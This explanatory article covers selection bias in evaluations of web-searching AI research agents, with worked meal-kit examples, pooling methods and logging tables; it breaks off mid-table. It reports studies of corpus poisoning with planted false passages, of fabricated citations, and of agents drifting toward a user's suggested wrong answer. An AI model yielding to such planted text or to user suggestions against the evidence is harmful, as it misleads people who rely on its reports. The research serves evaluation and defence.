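# Selection bias in evaluations of agents that retrieve information from the web

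## How a search agent's evidence becomes a biased sample

A search agent is a language model that writes search queries, chooses which results to open, decides when to stop, and answers from what it has read. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer versions called "deep research", which return a long report with citations. Whatever the question, the agent reads a very small part of what exists. Selection bias is systematic error that arises when the chance of seeing a piece of evidence depends on its content. If an agent is more likely to find and open pages that favour one answer, its conclusion will lean towards that answer even when every page is honestly written and every citation is accurate.

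Survivorship bias is selection bias in which successes remain visible and failures disappear. In the usual example, from finance, a list of the mutual funds on sale today leaves out the funds that did badly and closed, so its average return is higher than the average across all the funds people bought. Something similar happens on the web, where thriving companies publish case studies and bankrupt ones usually stop paying for their websites.

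### One question, step by step

*A Survey of LLM-based Deep Search Agents* (Xi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent plans, searches or opens a page, examines the results and revises its plan, repeating these steps until it judges that it has enough information. It then selects the most relevant material and writes an answer. Some systems write all their queries at the start and run them in parallel, but the survey finds a trend towards designs in which each query can depend on the previous query's results. In those designs, an early skew in the results can contribute to a later one.

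In an invented example, an investor asks a search agent whether meal-kit delivery is a lasting business. The agent first searches for "successful meal-kit companies", wording that already favours pages about companies that succeeded. A search engine ranks pages against the query and returns the top few. The next steps are easiest to see in *OpenResearcher* (2026), an open pipeline for producing research runs, whose agent has three tools. "Search" returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a short snippet; "open" fetches the full text of one page; "find" locates an exact phrase inside it. The investor's agent opens two results, reads them, writes another query, opens a few more pages and decides that it can answer.

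Documents drop out at every step, so we distinguish three sets. The candidate pool is the set of documents that the evidence the agent reads is supposed to represent. It is fixed before the evaluation, and the next section covers how to build it. Surfaced evidence means the documents that appear in the search results, whether or not the agent opens them. Opened evidence means the documents whose full text the agent reads.

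Current products surface many more pages than they open. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) covers 18 runs each of an OpenAI and an Anthropic agent. The OpenAI agent's 247 queries returned 1,777 source records, and its reports held 313 citations; the Anthropic agent's 203 queries returned 1,890 records, and its reports held 961. One address can appear in several records, so dividing citations by records does not give the share of pages used. The Anthropic agent could fetch full pages in every run but never did. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that five systems all cite mostly from search results rather than from pages they opened. However, Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so outsiders can't see how much text the model got from the search alone. For such a product, a count of opened pages may understate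 how much the agent read.

### Early finds redirect the search

When several directions look plausible, an agent that works through one sequence of steps has to pick one, and that choice limits its later searches. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted failed runs by the earliest error from which the agent could not recover. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, about 78% of failures came at the exploration stage, before the agent had a reliable direction. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, the figure was around 6%. So committing early is mainly a danger when a question leaves many leads open, as the investor's does.

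A paired experiment gives cleaner evidence that what an agent reads changes what it looks for. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the web search of a public agent, Open Deep Research, with fixed sets of documents on 36 debatable claims. The two runs in each pair started from the same state, with the same first query and the same random draws, but one saw supporting documents listed first and the other saw opposing documents first. By the fourth round, 63.9% of the pairs had produced different queries, and 75.0% had selected different sequences of documents. The difference in queries is the clearer sign that earlier reading affects later searches, because the order of the list can change a document choice directly but can change a query only through what the agent has already seen.

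Logs from ordinary use fit this picture, though more loosely. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents had sent to a research search service. On average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in results returned earlier in the session. Only 9% of moves from one query to the next broadened the search. Ning and colleagues stress that a shared word doesn't prove that the earlier page prompted the query.

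The idea for a query may well not come from the pages the agent has already retrieved. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the queries grew out of the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% late in the search. This result and the earlier one can both be true, since the earlier one counts words, this one counts leading ideas, and they come from different agents. Where a query starts matters less for selection bias than one might expect. A query based on the model's hunch about meal kits favours pages that match the hunch, just as a query based on an early success story favours more success stories.

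What an agent finds early also affects when it stops searching. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, added eight paraphrased copies of one false claim to a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages and left the passage with the true answer in place. The copies reduced the searches made by Search-R1, an agent that learned to search by reinforcement learning, from 2.49 per question to about 1.9. Copies of the true claim reduced them by the same amount, so the agent was stopping because a passage stated an answer, whether or not it was true. Each of three agents reached the original passage with the true answer in 53–72% of runs when the collection held one false copy and in 20–31% when it held eight, counting only questions that the agent had answered correctly without the copies.

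### Twenty documents, five opened

Xiao and colleagues put a number on all this by giving each document a score from −1 (against) to +1 (for). The pool average is the mean score over the whole candidate pool:

pool average = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

where Y is a document's score and N is the number of documents. The opened average is the same mean over opened evidence only; their paper calls it the Opened Mean.

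Suppose the meal-kit pool holds 20 documents, 10 that support the claim that the business lasts (scored +1 each) and 10 that oppose it (scored −1 each). The pool average is 0. The agent opens four supporting documents and one opposing one, so the average of the opened documents is (4 − 1) / 5 = +0.6. The agent then reports that the evidence mostly favours meal kits and cites all five. Each cited page exists and supports the sentence attached to it, so checking the citations would not reveal that the pool is evenly split.

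Xiao and colleagues point out that the pool average, zero in this case, is a target for auditing a search over a fixed set of documents and does not describe the whole web or establish the true answer to the question. Weighting every document equally is a convention. If the ten supporting documents were audited accounts and the ten opposing ones were blog posts, an evaluator would have good reason to fix different weights in advance.

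A single run like this does not establish a bias either. An agent that picked five documents at random from this pool would get at least four supporting ones about 15% of the time, and at least four on the same side, supporting or opposing, about 30% of the time. Real agents also vary a good deal between runs. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) reports that when identical prompts were run repeatedly on commercial deep-research tools, roughly 70% of the cited references changed between any two runs, even for the most consistent model.

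Bias is the shift from the pool average that persists across repeated runs. In principle, it is measured by comparing the pool average with the expected opened average under a search policy, meaning the rules or model behaviour that determine queries, document choice and stopping. If the agent ran 20 times on the meal-kit question and chose documents blindly, the mean of the 20 opened averages would usually fall within about 0.18 of zero. A mean near +0.6 would be very hard to attribute to luck, even if the runs had hardly any pages in common.

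### Other faults in a cited report

Selection bias is easy to confuse with false sources and invented citations, which need different fixes. A company's press release may overstate its customer numbers, and an agent that sampled a pool perfectly could still repeat the error. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) classed 10.7% of the web addresses from two deep research agents as fabricated, compared with 4.8% of those from eight models with ordinary search. A link checker can catch many fabricated addresses, but the five meal-kit citations would pass it.

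Misuse of a good source is harder to separate, because from the outside it produces the same wrong answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds in which they knew the right answer and what each document supported. In one test the first results page listed a document for the wrong answer above a document for the right one. Anthropic's Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right-supporting document, and adopted it in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't. That looks like selection. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right-supporting document in 181 of 200 trials and adopted the wrong answer in 66% of those. Its trouble began after the evidence had arrived, and a better search would have done little for it. (The models themselves chose what to open, so these splits describe a pattern and don't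 prove a cause.)

Other studies disagree on whether the larger fault is missing the evidence or failing to use it once retrieved. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, with eight false copies in the collection, agents switched to the false answer 25–34% of the time when they retrieved the original passage and 70–85% of the time when they missed it. Most of the damage there came from missing the passage. *LiveBrowseComp* reports worse failures after retrieval. The four models measured used answer-supporting evidence within the next three rounds in fewer than a third of cases. An evaluator can't tell from a wrong answer alone which fault caused it.

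### Why more reading does not cure it

Opening fifty pages instead of five reduces chance error, but it does little to correct a selection rule that prefers one side, because the same rule picks the extra pages. An agent that opens four supporting pages for each opposing one will have opened eight supporting and two opposing pages after ten, and the average of its opened pages will still be +0.6. In a pool of 20, the agent eventually runs out of supporting documents, and if it reads all 20 it gets the correct average of 0. On the open web, it never reads all the relevant pages, so the bias remains.

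Survey statisticians have a well-measured case of this. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official US counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited with more care, tracked the official figure well. By their calculation the Facebook survey in April was no more accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people. They write the error of any sample average as a product:

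sample average − true average = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured value. ρ is the correlation between an item's value and whether it got into the sample, and a simple random sample keeps it close to zero. In the meal-kit case, N is 20, n is 5 and σ is 1, so the square root is 1.73. With ρ at 0.35, the product is the same 0.6 as before. When the sample doubles to eight and two, the square root falls to 1 but ρ rises to 0.6, so the error is still 0.6.

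A larger sample also makes a biased estimate look more certain, because the margin of error narrows around the wrong number. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains that variance shrinks as a sample grows but selection bias does not, so bias makes up nearly all of the error in a very large sample. A report with fifty one-sided citations has the same problem, and will probably persuade more readers than one with five.

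Search agents show both effects. Xiao and colleagues let agents search for up to ten rounds on the same kind of debatable claims. Reading more helped, as the mean error in the average stance of the documents they opened fell from 0.84 after one round to 0.41 after ten. But in the ten-round searches, that average stance still differed by 0.96 on a 2-point-wide scale, depending on whether the same documents were listed with the supporting or the opposing ones first.

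Xi and colleagues cite contrary evidence that agents' performance rises smoothly with the number of searches allowed. But much of the testing in this field uses questions with a single findable answer. One good page found late in the search can settle those questions, but not whether meal kits last. Even on questions with one answer, Yang and colleagues report that larger search budgets alone failed to recover the passage that the false copies had displaced. To reduce the bias, either the agent must use the extra searches to look where the old rule would not have sent it, or the evaluator must correct the average using the recorded chance that the agent would open each document.

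### Judging from the web, and judging the agent

An evaluator is whoever forms a judgement from retrieved evidence, which happens in two different situations. In one, as in the meal-kit case, the agent itself is the evaluator. It judges an industry, a treatment or a factual claim from the pages it found, and a skew in those pages directly biases its verdict.

In the other situation, a person or a second model judges the agent, typically by reading its report and checking its sources. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) does this on a large scale. Part of its scoring measures the number and percentage of citations in a report that the cited pages support. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report. These measures are sensible, but they cover only pages that the agent under test supplied. The meal-kit report would therefore get five out of five, and the nine opposing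 documents the agent never opened could not lower this part of its score.

The evaluator's sample can be more biased than the agent's, since the agent also chooses what to cite. If it leaves the one opposing document out of its report, the evaluator sees four sources, all in favour, and an average of +1. Some products don't let the evaluator see what the agent found beyond what it reports. According to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, the interface to Gemini Deep Research returns only the finished text and its links, with no record of browsing. An evaluator with only this output cannot tell whether the missing opposing documents never appeared in the search results, appeared but were not opened, or included one that the agent read and left out.

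## Define the evidence that should be represented and record the search

An evaluator must compare a report with a pool of candidate documents that the agent did not choose to notice that an opposing document is missing. To find the step at which the document was lost, the evaluator also needs a record of what the agent saw. The pool must be defined before the evaluator reads the agent's answer, because an evaluator who decides afterward which documents count can unintentionally choose ones that agree with the answer.

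### What to fix before the search

The investor's question, whether meal-kit delivery is a lasting business, is too vague to audit. One workable version is whether companies that launched a weekly meal kit in Europe or North America between 2012 and 2018 were still selling it five years later. This version specifies which companies are eligible, the region and the period, and it counts closed companies equally with surviving ones.

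The evaluator also has to choose between counting documents and counting cases. Suppose ten companies fit the description. Four survived and have 12 articles each, while six closed and have two articles each. If every article scores +1 when its company survived and −1 when it closed, the average is (48 − 12) / 60 = +0.6. Scoring each company once in the same way gives (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2. For a question about how companies fare, the company is the right unit, and the articles are only evidence of what happened to it. A disputed claim, such as whether meal kits reduce food waste, has no such cases to count, so the natural unit is the document or the study behind it.

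The record should also include the scoring rule and the meaning of a zero. Xiao and colleagues scored each medical study as the probability that it reported a significant increase in some outcome minus the probability that it reported a significant decrease. This score does not depend on the size of the effect, and a zero can mean either that the study probably found no difference or that an increase and a decrease were equally probable.

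Finally, the evaluator sets a cut-off date for documents and saves a copy of each one. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) estimates a yearly turnover of about 27% in the addresses of German university websites. At that rate, an agent that runs a year after the evaluator built the pool searches a noticeably different web.

### Weights and copies

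With weights, the pool average becomes:

weighted average = (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + w_N Y_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

where w is a document's weight. Equal weights leave little room for manipulation, but they ignore quality. Xiao and colleagues also allow weights for quality or for repeated sources, if the evaluator sets them in advance.

The choice of rule can change the answer. Suppose that in the earlier pool of 20 documents, with ten on each side and an average of 0, five of the supporting documents reprint one press release. Merging them leaves six supporting and ten opposing documents, and the average falls to −4/16 = −0.25. If two of the six and one of the ten are audited accounts, and the evaluator gives audited accounts a weight of 3, the supporting documents have a total weight of 10 and the opposing documents 12, so the average is −2/22, or about −0.09. An evaluator who picked the rule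 after seeing these numbers could report either an even split or a lean against meal kits. It is safer to name the main rule beforehand and report the equal-weight average next to its result.

Quality weights can also introduce survivorship bias. A start-up that closes in its second year may never publish audited accounts, so giving more weight to audited accounts favours companies that lasted. The evaluator could give the same weight to an insolvency administrator's report, which is also based on the company's books.

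Merging copies is easy when the text is identical and much harder when each outlet has rewritten the story. Yang and colleagues planted paraphrased false copies in their experiment, and a filter for identical text would have kept all eight. Two documents should count as one source if they depend on the same original. The evaluator can test this by asking whether an error in the press release would also make the article wrong. Two reporters who each interviewed former staff are separate sources even if their articles look alike. An evaluator who wants to keep every copy in the pool can give each of the five reprints a weight of one fifth, which has the same effect as merging them.

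### Building a pool without a list of the web

Survey statisticians normally get a representative sample by drawing at random from a complete list, called a frame. Dobra and Fienberg (2004) point out in *How Large Is the World Wide Web?* that the web has no such list, so nobody can take a valid probability sample from it directly. Even with a list, random draws would not work for most questions. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains that relevant documents are usually so rare in a large collection that a random sample of practical size should contain none.

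Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, deal with this by pooling. They run many search systems on the same question, combine the top results from each and have people judge every document in the combined set. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how this was done for TREC-8, a 1999 collection from the Text REtrieval Conferences with about 525,000 documents and 50 topics. The organisers pooled the top 100 results from each of 71 sets of search results, which left between 1,046 and 2,992 documents to judge per topic. A pool's quality depends on how deep it goes into each ranking and on how much the searches differ. In TREC-8, most of the relevant documents that only one team found came from searches in which a person had intervened, for instance by rewording queries. An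 afternoon of searching by hand may therefore add more to a pool than another batch of automatic queries.

*Searching the World Wide Web* (Lawrence and Giles, 1998) found that six search engines together returned about 3.5 times as many documents as one alone. The gain is probably smaller now, since *On Low Overlap Among Search Results of Academic Search Engines* (2017) cites work showing that results from Google and Bing largely agree. For meal kits, an insolvency register or a trade-press archive would probably add more than a second general search engine.

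Differently worded queries are the other source of variety. *Boosting Search Performance Using Query Variations* (2018) uses a collection in which crowd workers read a short backstory for each of 100 topics and typed the query they would use, producing 10,835 queries in total. Language models can generate some queries cheaply. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, a fixed test collection for search agents, Chen, Ma and colleagues had a model split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected up to 100 results for each.

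Evidence is mixed on whether model-written queries can replace human ones. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reports that the two lead to similar pools of documents. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) cites later studies in which model-written queries changed the results of evaluations. It also looks in such queries for concepts that are prominent in the relevant documents but that human searchers did not use. For example, a model that has learned to associate meal kits with failure could put the names of failed companies into its queries, which would skew the pool toward failures before any agent had run. Showing the model only the question and mixing in queries written by people reduces this risk, but can't remove what the model learned in training.

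### Checks borrowed from systematic reviews

Medical reviewers try to find every trial on a topic, and they have measured how often careful searches miss relevant studies. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that two large medical databases plus Google Scholar recovered 96% of the relevant references across all the reviews studied. For a single review, however, the chance of missing more than 5% of them was 33%. An evaluator with one question faces the same risk as a single review, so a method's good average gives limited assurance that it will find nearly all the relevant evidence for that question.

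Following references finds some of the documents that queries miss. In *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, 24 of the 46 studies that two databases missed appeared in the reference lists of other included studies. On the web, an evaluator can similarly follow links and named sources. Links from success stories may well lead to more success stories, so the evaluator should start from reports of failure as well as success.

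Another check is to count how many already known items the search finds. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three search filters against 1,456 trials that earlier reviews had included, and the filters retrieved between 91% and 98% of them. For the meal-kit pool, the evaluator could take company names from an old industry directory, printed before anyone knew which would survive, and count how many appear in the pool. If few of the closed companies appear, the pool may underrepresent them even if the overall count looks good.

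Reviewers can also wrongly exclude eligible documents that the search found. In a large literature review, *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded records and restored seven. From this, the review estimates that it kept 98.6% of the eligible papers its searches returned. The estimate does not cover papers that the searches, which were in English only, failed to return. A simple test can detect the opposite mistake, accepting irrelevant documents. In the student exercise described in *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), the organisers added random documents about unrelated topics, and a judge who marked one as relevant had probably not read it.

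It is less clear when to stop adding to the pool. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping once the evidence is sufficient for the decision at hand, because a fixed recall target can force people to read documents that no longer change the answer. That makes sense for a reviewer with limited resources, but it seems risky for a pool meant to reveal when an agent stops searching too early, since the search that builds the pool could also stop too early. Writing down a fixed list of engines, queries and result depths before the search avoids this problem.

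### Documents that nobody has judged

Even with a good pool, an agent on the open web will open pages outside it. TREC conventionally counts these as not relevant. This penalises a system for finding something new, and how much this matters depends on the pool. For each of six families of retrieval model, *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) treated the documents that only that family had found as not relevant. This reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems across three datasets, but none on a fourth, where the families' results overlapped more.

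Voorhees and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they had people judge 3,842 more documents from TREC-8, retrieved by modern neural systems and some previously unused 1999 entries. Only 158 were relevant, and the ranking of 134 sets of results hardly changed. But TREC-8 had deep pools, varied searches and a closed collection. Voorhees and colleagues note that pooling cannot build a reliable collection from an arbitrarily large set of documents unless the judging budget also grows, so someone with a few hundred judged web pages shouldn't count on a similar result.

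*Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) lists two alternatives, dropping the unjudged documents or reporting the range of scores they could produce, and finds drawbacks in all the options. Suppose the meal-kit agent opens ten documents, of which four support the claim, two oppose it and four are unjudged. If the unjudged documents count as irrelevant and score 0, the average for the opened documents is +0.2. Dropping them gives +0.33, but assumes they resemble the other six. The full range runs from −0.2, if all four oppose the claim, to +0.6, if all four support it. Only the range shows that the average could be negative, and reading the four unjudged documents would determine whether it is.

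Judging new documents as they turned up removed all 19 reversals in the 2026 experiment, but adding them to the pool can hide the bias an evaluator wants to measure. If an agent favours success stories and the evaluator adds each one the agent finds, the pool average moves towards the agent's answer and the measured bias shrinks. The evaluator can instead score the new documents, preferably without knowing which agent found them, and keep the original pool as the target. If that pool contains too little evidence, the evaluator should extend it with new searches on both sides and then compare every agent again.

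### Estimating what the searches missed

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much both missed. This method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wildlife. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a later catch.

Suppose search A finds 40 eligible documents and search B finds 30, with 12 in common. B has found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If B was equally likely to find any eligible document, its 30 documents are also about 30% of the total, so the total is about 100:

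estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of documents that each search found, and m is the number that both found. Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different documents, which leaves an estimated 42 unseen. Chapman's small-sample correction, given in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, giving about 97 documents in total. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 10 shared documents the simple formula would give 120, and with 15 it would give 80.

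The formula assumes that every document is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Dobra and Fienberg explain why web search violates both assumptions. Engines find pages by following links, so they tend to index the same popular pages and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose there are 200 eligible documents, 50 prominent and 150 obscure. Search A finds 30 of the prominent ones and 10 of the obscure ones, and search B finds 20 and 10. Even if the searches are independent within each group, they will share about 12 prominent documents and perhaps one obscure one. The formula then gives about 95, less than half the true number, because both searches find prominent documents more easily, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

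Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed 575 queries that Lawrence and Giles had sent to six engines, which together found 49,416 pages. Only seven of the 15 possible pairs of engines gave an estimate of the total above the number of pages already found. The average estimate was 50,440, while a model that let some pages be easier to find than others gave 184,160. Better models still leave uncertainty. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes one medical review for which two models estimated 82 and 127 missing articles.

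Searches can also overlap too little, which makes the formula overstate the total. For example, a query for successful meal-kit companies and a query for failed ones will share few pages. Each search should therefore cover both successes and failures, and the evaluator should run both searches on the same day and merge duplicate pages before counting.

Estimating the supporting and opposing totals separately can suggest which side the missing documents are on, which a single total can't do. Suppose that, of the documents above, search A found 28 supporting and 12 opposing, search B found 20 and 10, and they shared 10 and 2. The 58 documents found split 38 to 20, an average of +0.31. The estimated totals are 28 × 20 / 10 = 56 supporting and 12 × 10 / 2 = 60 opposing, which is close to even. An overlap of two is far too small for a reliable estimate (one more shared opposing document would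 cut the 60 to 40), but the result is a good reason to search harder for opposing documents.

### What to log

The log should record each stage of the search separately. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) records which documents the search returned, which the agent saw as excerpts, which it opened and which it cited. With GPT-5.5, the searches returned 94.7% of the documents needed to answer the questions. The agent saw excerpts from 73.6% of the needed documents and opened or cited 58.9%. Each search could return up to 1,000 documents but initially displayed only five, so the log should count a document as skipped only if the agent read its excerpt and passed over it, not if the document was at rank 400 and the agent never saw it.

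| What to log | Later test that needs it |
|---|---|
| Every query, in order, including those that returned nothing | Whether the wording of queries makes the evidence one-sided |
| Full result lists, with ranks and the excerpts displayed | Whether result order and source choice change the conclusion |
| Pages opened, with a saved copy of the text | The opened average, and grading the report against the pool |
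| Pages displayed but skipped | Whether the agent passed over failure cases and counter-evidence |
| The chance of opening each available document, where the system exposes it | Correcting the average |
| Each decision to continue or stop, with the remaining budget | Separating early stopping from poor selection as the cause of a skew |
| Date and time of each search, and each page's publication date | Separating a page the agent missed from one that did not yet exist |
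| Engine, version, language, region and any tool errors | Comparing agents that had the same access |

Search results need to be saved along with the queries, because rerunning a query later can return different results. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports that even on a fixed collection, 3 of 147 logged calls returned different rows when rerun, because the database could choose different items when there were ties at the cut-off. Results from commercial search engines are even less repeatable, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the companies keep their ranking methods private and may change them without notice. When a person does the searching, a browser extension such as the one in *SearchLog* (2026) can record the queries, rankings and page snapshots.

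The log should also include runs that crash or time out, because dropping them without disclosing it introduces survivorship bias into the evaluation. *Inspire* (2026), a benchmark for scientific literature search, reports the numbers of expected, attempted, completed and scored runs before computing any average.

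## Test whether the queries make the evidence one-sided

A search engine returns documents that match a query, so a one-sided query can skew the evidence before the agent opens any of them. An evaluator with a pool and a full log can measure this by asking the same question in favourable, neutral and unfavourable words and comparing the pages returned.

### How wording selects evidence

A query can presuppose its answer, as "successful meal-kit companies" does. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of people, with 9,906 participants. When participants wrote their own Google queries on six topics, a coder judged between 9% and 34% of the queries to lean one way, depending on the topic. The queries tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). In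 another study, where people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the query to confirm a belief, which suggests that people can write a query that favours an answer without meaning to.

Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, beliefs after the search differed in the direction of the assigned query. For caffeine, they added a query that covered both benefits and risks. On a seven-point scale, beliefs averaged 5.06 after the benefits query, 4.43 after the balanced one and 3.51 after the risks query. In a small study of 130 people, searching a second time didn't weaken the link between initial and final beliefs.

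A query can return one-sided evidence if it includes words that only one side uses. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked people to check news articles by searching and recorded their Google results. One false article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while none of the queries with "famine" but not "engineered" did. Across all the false articles, 77% of queries that copied the headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the original article from the results reduced these figures to 57% and 18%, so most of the gap came from other pages. People may have copied headlines more often for stories that reliable outlets had ignored, which would exaggerate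 the gap. In the meal-kit case, searching for "category disruptor" probably returns investor presentations, and searching for "unsecured creditors" probably returns insolvency reports.

In all five of their experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false articles, but *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that searching reduced misbelief on average. The reduction was largest among people who already leaned towards the false claim and were told to confirm it. That experiment varied people's goals and let them choose their own wording, so it doesn't rule out an effect of wording. Its results suggest that evaluators should examine the queries themselves instead of guessing from the searcher's motives.

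An omitted constraint is harder to spot, because the query can look neutral. The investor's question is about companies that launched between 2012 and 2018. If the agent searches for "meal-kit companies Europe" without the dates, the search engine will probably return companies that are still trading and leave out those that have closed. An evaluator can list the constraints in the question and mark which ones each logged query contains. A query that includes every constraint may return nothing, so each constraint only needs to appear in at least one query during the run.

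Finally, a follow-up query can narrow the search to whatever the agent found first. An agent that reads about one fast-growing company may put its name into the next query, and then nearly every result will be about that company. *DeepRewind* (2026) ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and varied which one a GPT-4o research agent started from. When the agent started from the least plausible belief, later evidence invalidated 46.4% of the conclusions it had committed to along the way. Starting from the most plausible one improved its results. The experiment measured the agent's conclusions, not the pages it retrieved, but it fits the idea that a bad first guess does more harm than wasting one query.

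### Run three wordings of one question

For the investor's question, a neutral query might be "meal-kit companies launched 2012–2018, what happened after five years". The favourable version ends instead with "still growing after five years", and the unfavourable one with "closed within five years". The evaluator keeps the other words the same, sends all three queries to the same search engine on the same day, and saves the same number of results from each. Someone then scores each page without knowing which query found it.

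Suppose the pool again holds ten supporting and ten opposing documents, and each query returns ten of them:

| Wording | Supporting pages | Opposing pages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 8 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Neutral | 7 | 3 | +0.4 |
| Unfavourable | 3 | 7 | −0.4 |

Changing only the wording moves the average by 1.0, half the width of the scale. Even the neutral wording mostly returned success stories, averaging +0.4 when the pool average is 0, perhaps because surviving companies have more prominent pages. An evaluator who compared the three wordings only with each other, rather than with the pool, would miss this separate problem.

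It also helps to measure how many pages two lists share, usually with Jaccard overlap, which is the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either. If the favourable and unfavourable lists share four pages and contain 16 different pages in total, the overlap is 4/16 = 0.25. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) uses this measure to compare the websites that Google, Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity cite for 100 queries and seven paraphrases of each. For a bias test, comparing individual pages is better, because one trade magazine can report both a company's launch and its closure. Overlap doesn't measure which list is more favourable, and two lists with no page in common can have the same average.

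Almost any rewording changes the results a little, so the evaluator needs several paraphrases of each version. If three neutral paraphrases give averages of +0.2, +0.4 and +0.4, a gap of 1.0 between favourable and unfavourable wordings is clearly larger than the ordinary variation, but a gap of 0.2 is not. The test also needs more than one question, because the pages about meal kits may be unusually one-sided.

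The evaluator should label each query by the answer its wording favours, not by its tone. For example, "meal-kit sceptics proved wrong" sounds negative but favours meal kits. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) compared neutral and negative queries in Germany, France and the UK. For queries about topics, negative wording consistently shifted the political orientation of results on Mojeek and Yandex, with smaller effects on Bing and Google. When the negative words targeted an individual instead of LGBTIQ+ people, results on all the engines shifted to the left.

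The wording of a question does not always have a detectable effect. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) tested 118 questions about baby care and pregnancy, each in a positive, neutral and negative version, and found no statistically significant association between the tone of the question and the tone of Google's generated answer (p = 0.08). This is mildly reassuring about the answers, but it doesn't show whether the three versions surfaced the same pages.

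So far this tests only the search engine. To test the agent, the evaluator gives it three versions of the user's question, runs each several times and logs the agent's queries. A careful agent might write similar queries for all three, and then the engine's sensitivity to wording does little harm. If the pages it finds follow the slant of the user's wording, the agent is passing that slant on. If all three versions lead mostly to success stories while the evaluator's own neutral queries return a balanced list, the agent's queries are adding their own slant.

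### Check that the evidence changed, not only the answer

A question's wording can change a model's answer even when the evidence stays the same. In *FramingQA* (2026), models answered inconsistently when questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics kept the same facts but named either the correct or an incorrect option. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found a similar pattern with health questions. Models answered correctly most often when the question presupposed the right answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it presupposed the wrong one. Comparing final answers is easier than scoring pages, but an evaluator who looked only at the answers could blame the search for a difference that arose when the model read the pages.

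Leung and Urminsky tested whether the query alone affects people's beliefs. They showed 251 participants the same balanced results about caffeine but told different groups that the results came from a query about benefits, risks or both. Beliefs did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.52), so the effect in the main experiment most likely came from the different pages participants saw.

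An evaluator can apply the same control to an agent by separating searching from answering. The evaluator gives the model the favourably worded question with the documents that the unfavourable query retrieved, and then does the reverse. If the model's answer follows the documents, the wording mattered mainly through its effect on retrieval. If the answer follows the question, better queries would not have helped much.

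### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Xiao and Yu measured searching, opening and answering separately in 200 of their small fictional worlds. Each world had three documents that supported the right answer, three that supported a wrong one, and some unrelated documents. One question asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one run of each pair, the agent received only the question. In the other, the user added that they believed the answer was Maren Corvane (the wrong answer) but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The agent could use each of its eight tool calls either to search, which returned up to three documents, or to open one document.

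Counter-evidence here means the documents that support the right answer. The table shows how many percentage points each measure fell when the user suggested the wrong answer. A negative number means the measure rose.

| Model | Accuracy | Runs that surfaced counter-evidence | Runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
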